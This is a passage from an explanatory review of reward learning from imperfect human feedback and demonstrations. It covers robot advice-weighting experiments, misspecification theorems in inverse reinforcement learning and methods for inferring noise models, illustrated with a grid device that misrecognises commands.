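Scherf and colleagues first simulated a small grid where the advice was wrong in only one state. They compared LUNAA with a robot whose confidence in its own policy rose over time at the same rate in every state. When the wrong advice varied, consistency and retrospective optimality were enough for LUNAA to learn faster than the baseline. When the same wrong advice came every time, these two cues gave no advantage, and LUNAA learned more slowly than a robot without advice. Adding a simulated behavioural cue that was right 95% of the time made LUNAA the fastest. But when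 half of the wrong advice came with confident behaviour, LUNAA again did worse than a robot without advice.

Scherf and colleagues then asked 28 people to advise a robot that sorted objects by weight. In the first two tasks, the objects and boxes had matching colours, which suggested the wrong sorting rule. People often chose the wrong box but gave mostly good advice about steps such as grasping. When simulated robots were trained on this recorded advice, LUNAA learned significantly faster than the baseline, using only consistency and retrospective optimality. The test compared repeated simulations, so it doesn't show how much the benefit would vary with new teachers. The baseline also followed a schedule, and one that estimated the advice's overall reliability would have been harder to beat.

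Response time was useful only when people knew they were unsure. In the third task, people took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. In the first task, where people got no feedback and could trust the misleading colours, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (1.60 versus 1.81 seconds). Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers had to exclude seven bearded participants from that analysis.

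Although the wrong advice came from people rather than a recogniser, the consistency cue also applies to recogniser errors. If the grid device tried the same move repeatedly on the carpet, 60% of the labels would be "right", and the consistency score would be only 0.2. If the noise changed 90% of "wrong" labels to "right", the score would be 0.8, and the learner would rely on labels that were nearly all incorrect. Retrospective optimality would detect this, but calculating it requires a reward from the environment, which the grid device doesn't have.

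### Which wrong models still give the right reward

A noise model is part of a broader assumption about how people's wishes relate to the recorded behaviour, and that assumption is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions are harmless. In their framework, the true reward produces behaviour through one rule, and the learner searches for a reward that would produce the same behaviour through another rule. They count a wrong assumption as harmless if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

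| Assumed model of the demonstrator | Optimal policies are still correct if | Ranking of all policies is still correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No error in the model is tolerable | Not even a correct model is enough |
| Softmax | Every action has some chance, and the best ones are the most frequent | Only η is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

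The softmax row applies directly to misread demonstrations. If a recogniser misreads 20% of commands and its errors are spread evenly over the other actions, the best action is still recorded most often, and a softmax learner with enough data still finds the optimal policy.

One-way errors are more dangerous. Suppose that in some state a person says "east" 55% of the time and "north" 45%, and the recogniser mistakes 15% of the "east" commands for "north" but never the reverse. The record will then show "north" 53% of the time, and the learner will wrongly infer that north is the better action, even though the recogniser is right on 92% of these commands.

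Even uniformly distributed errors fail the stricter standard, because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, and no change in η can reproduce that effect. The learned reward may therefore identify the best behaviour but misrank the alternatives.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong transition rule or a wrong discount factor γ. A camera that consistently misplaces a robot could lead a learner to infer the wrong transition rule. But the discount result need not hold when the possible rewards are restricted. On the grid, the shortest route to the goal is best for any γ between 0 and 1, so a wrong γ does not change the optimal policy for any of the 25 goals.

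The plain-language summary *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) names two limits of the analysis. It assumes infinite data, and it counts a reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, without measuring how wrong it is. The theorems also concern demonstrations, so they suggest what to look out for with "right" and "wrong" labels but do not provide a guarantee.

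### How small errors can become large ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the size of the error. They first show that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model but leads the learner to a reward whose squared distance from the true reward is more than half the maximum possible. This holds even though every recorded action is the one that demonstrator was most likely to take.

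The proof relies on a contrived demonstrator. In one example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and a single number θ determines which are best. The demonstrator follows the softmax model except when θ is below 0.001, when actions within a tiny interval around the one recorded action are a billion times as likely as the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, the model is still almost exactly right overall. But because the recorded action lies inside the interval, a learner that assumes the softmax model can badly misjudge θ.

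This theorem doesn't apply to feedback that is only "right" or "wrong", which allows no such interval. It could in principle apply to raw brain signals, which vary continuously. The carpet is a different problem, because the learner's model is badly wrong in one place rather than slightly wrong everywhere.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. The proof assumes that the log-probability of every action curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again.

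Random flips break this condition because they keep every label's probability at or above the flip rate. The curve flattens out instead of continuing to bend downwards, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner whose likelihood includes the flip rate.

KL divergence is still a useful measure of how wrong a noise model is. If the learner assumes a 20% error rate and the true rate is 25%, the divergence is 0.007 nats per signal. For moves on the carpet that the person calls "wrong", it is 0.38 nats. The bound averages over the states visited, so the same noise model gets worse as the device spends more time on the carpet.

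Experiments supported the reassuring result. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position. As the researchers changed the learner's model of the players from near-optimal play towards the way they really played, the error in the inferred position fell. However, the learner had to infer only one number, and the theory assumes that the data identify the reward uniquely.

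### Learning how the feedback goes wrong

A robot can consider several noise models instead of assuming one. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) describes a robot that keeps a joint probability for each combination of task and teaching strategy. In a simulation, people taught a robot which screws counted as short, either by pointing to one near the limit or by picking any short screw. A robot that inferred both the limit and the strategy made fewer mistakes than one that always assumed the same strategy. It still made fewer mistakes over time when 90% of the simulated people used the assumed strategy and it had initially assigned both strategies equal probability.

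The same approach helps on the carpet. Suppose the learner considers two noise models equally likely, one with a 20% error rate everywhere and another with the correct rates for the carpet. The 12 "right"s and 8 "wrong"s then favour the true goal by 8 to 1, instead of favouring the wrong one by about 250 to 1. If the learner gives the carpet model a prior probability of only 10%, the feedback favours neither goal by much. Allowing for even a small chance of biased errors therefore prevents false confidence, but the designer has to think of the bias in advance.

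Losey and O'Malley suggest handling changing strategies with a forgetting factor, which gives older evidence less weight. On the grid, it would make sense to apply this factor to evidence about the recogniser but not to evidence about the goal, provided the person's goal hasn't changed.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid specifying a behaviour model at all. They cite a 2018 proof that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward and their way of acting from behaviour alone. Their remedy is to collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is known:

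1. One neural network turns a set of recorded trajectories into a summary of the task.
2. Another takes this summary and a state, and predicts the reward in that state.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error between predicted and known rewards.

With enough data and under standard assumptions, this method gives the best predictions the behaviour allows, however irrational it is. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards accurately even from very poor demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues did not test misrecognised feedback, but a designer could give people known goals, record the recogniser's output, errors included, and train on that. If the device crossed the carpet often enough in training, the networks could learn how much a "right" recorded there indicates about the person's goal.

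The method suits stable faults better than faults that change over time, because it requires the same mix of behaviour in training and in use. A new motor, a tired user or a different microphone would violate this condition, and the networks would apply the old corrections to new errors.

Some ambiguity may remain whatever the method. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes keeping every reward that fits the feedback, then choosing the action whose worst-case loss under those rewards is smallest. If the feedback doesn't show whether a person wants a robot arm to pass 20 cm or 30 cm from a glass, and the loss is the distance from the preferred path, the arm should pass at 25 cm. The smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task, so a designer can use it to decide whether to collect more.

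This protects against missing information, but a single misread label can remove the true reward from the set. A more tolerant version could keep every goal that contradicts at most 7 of 20 labels. With random errors at a 20% rate, the true goal would stay in the set 97% of the time. On the carpet, the true goal would stay only 2% of the time, and the wrong goal 42%. Often neither would remain, but an empty set is at least a clear sign that the noise model is wrong.
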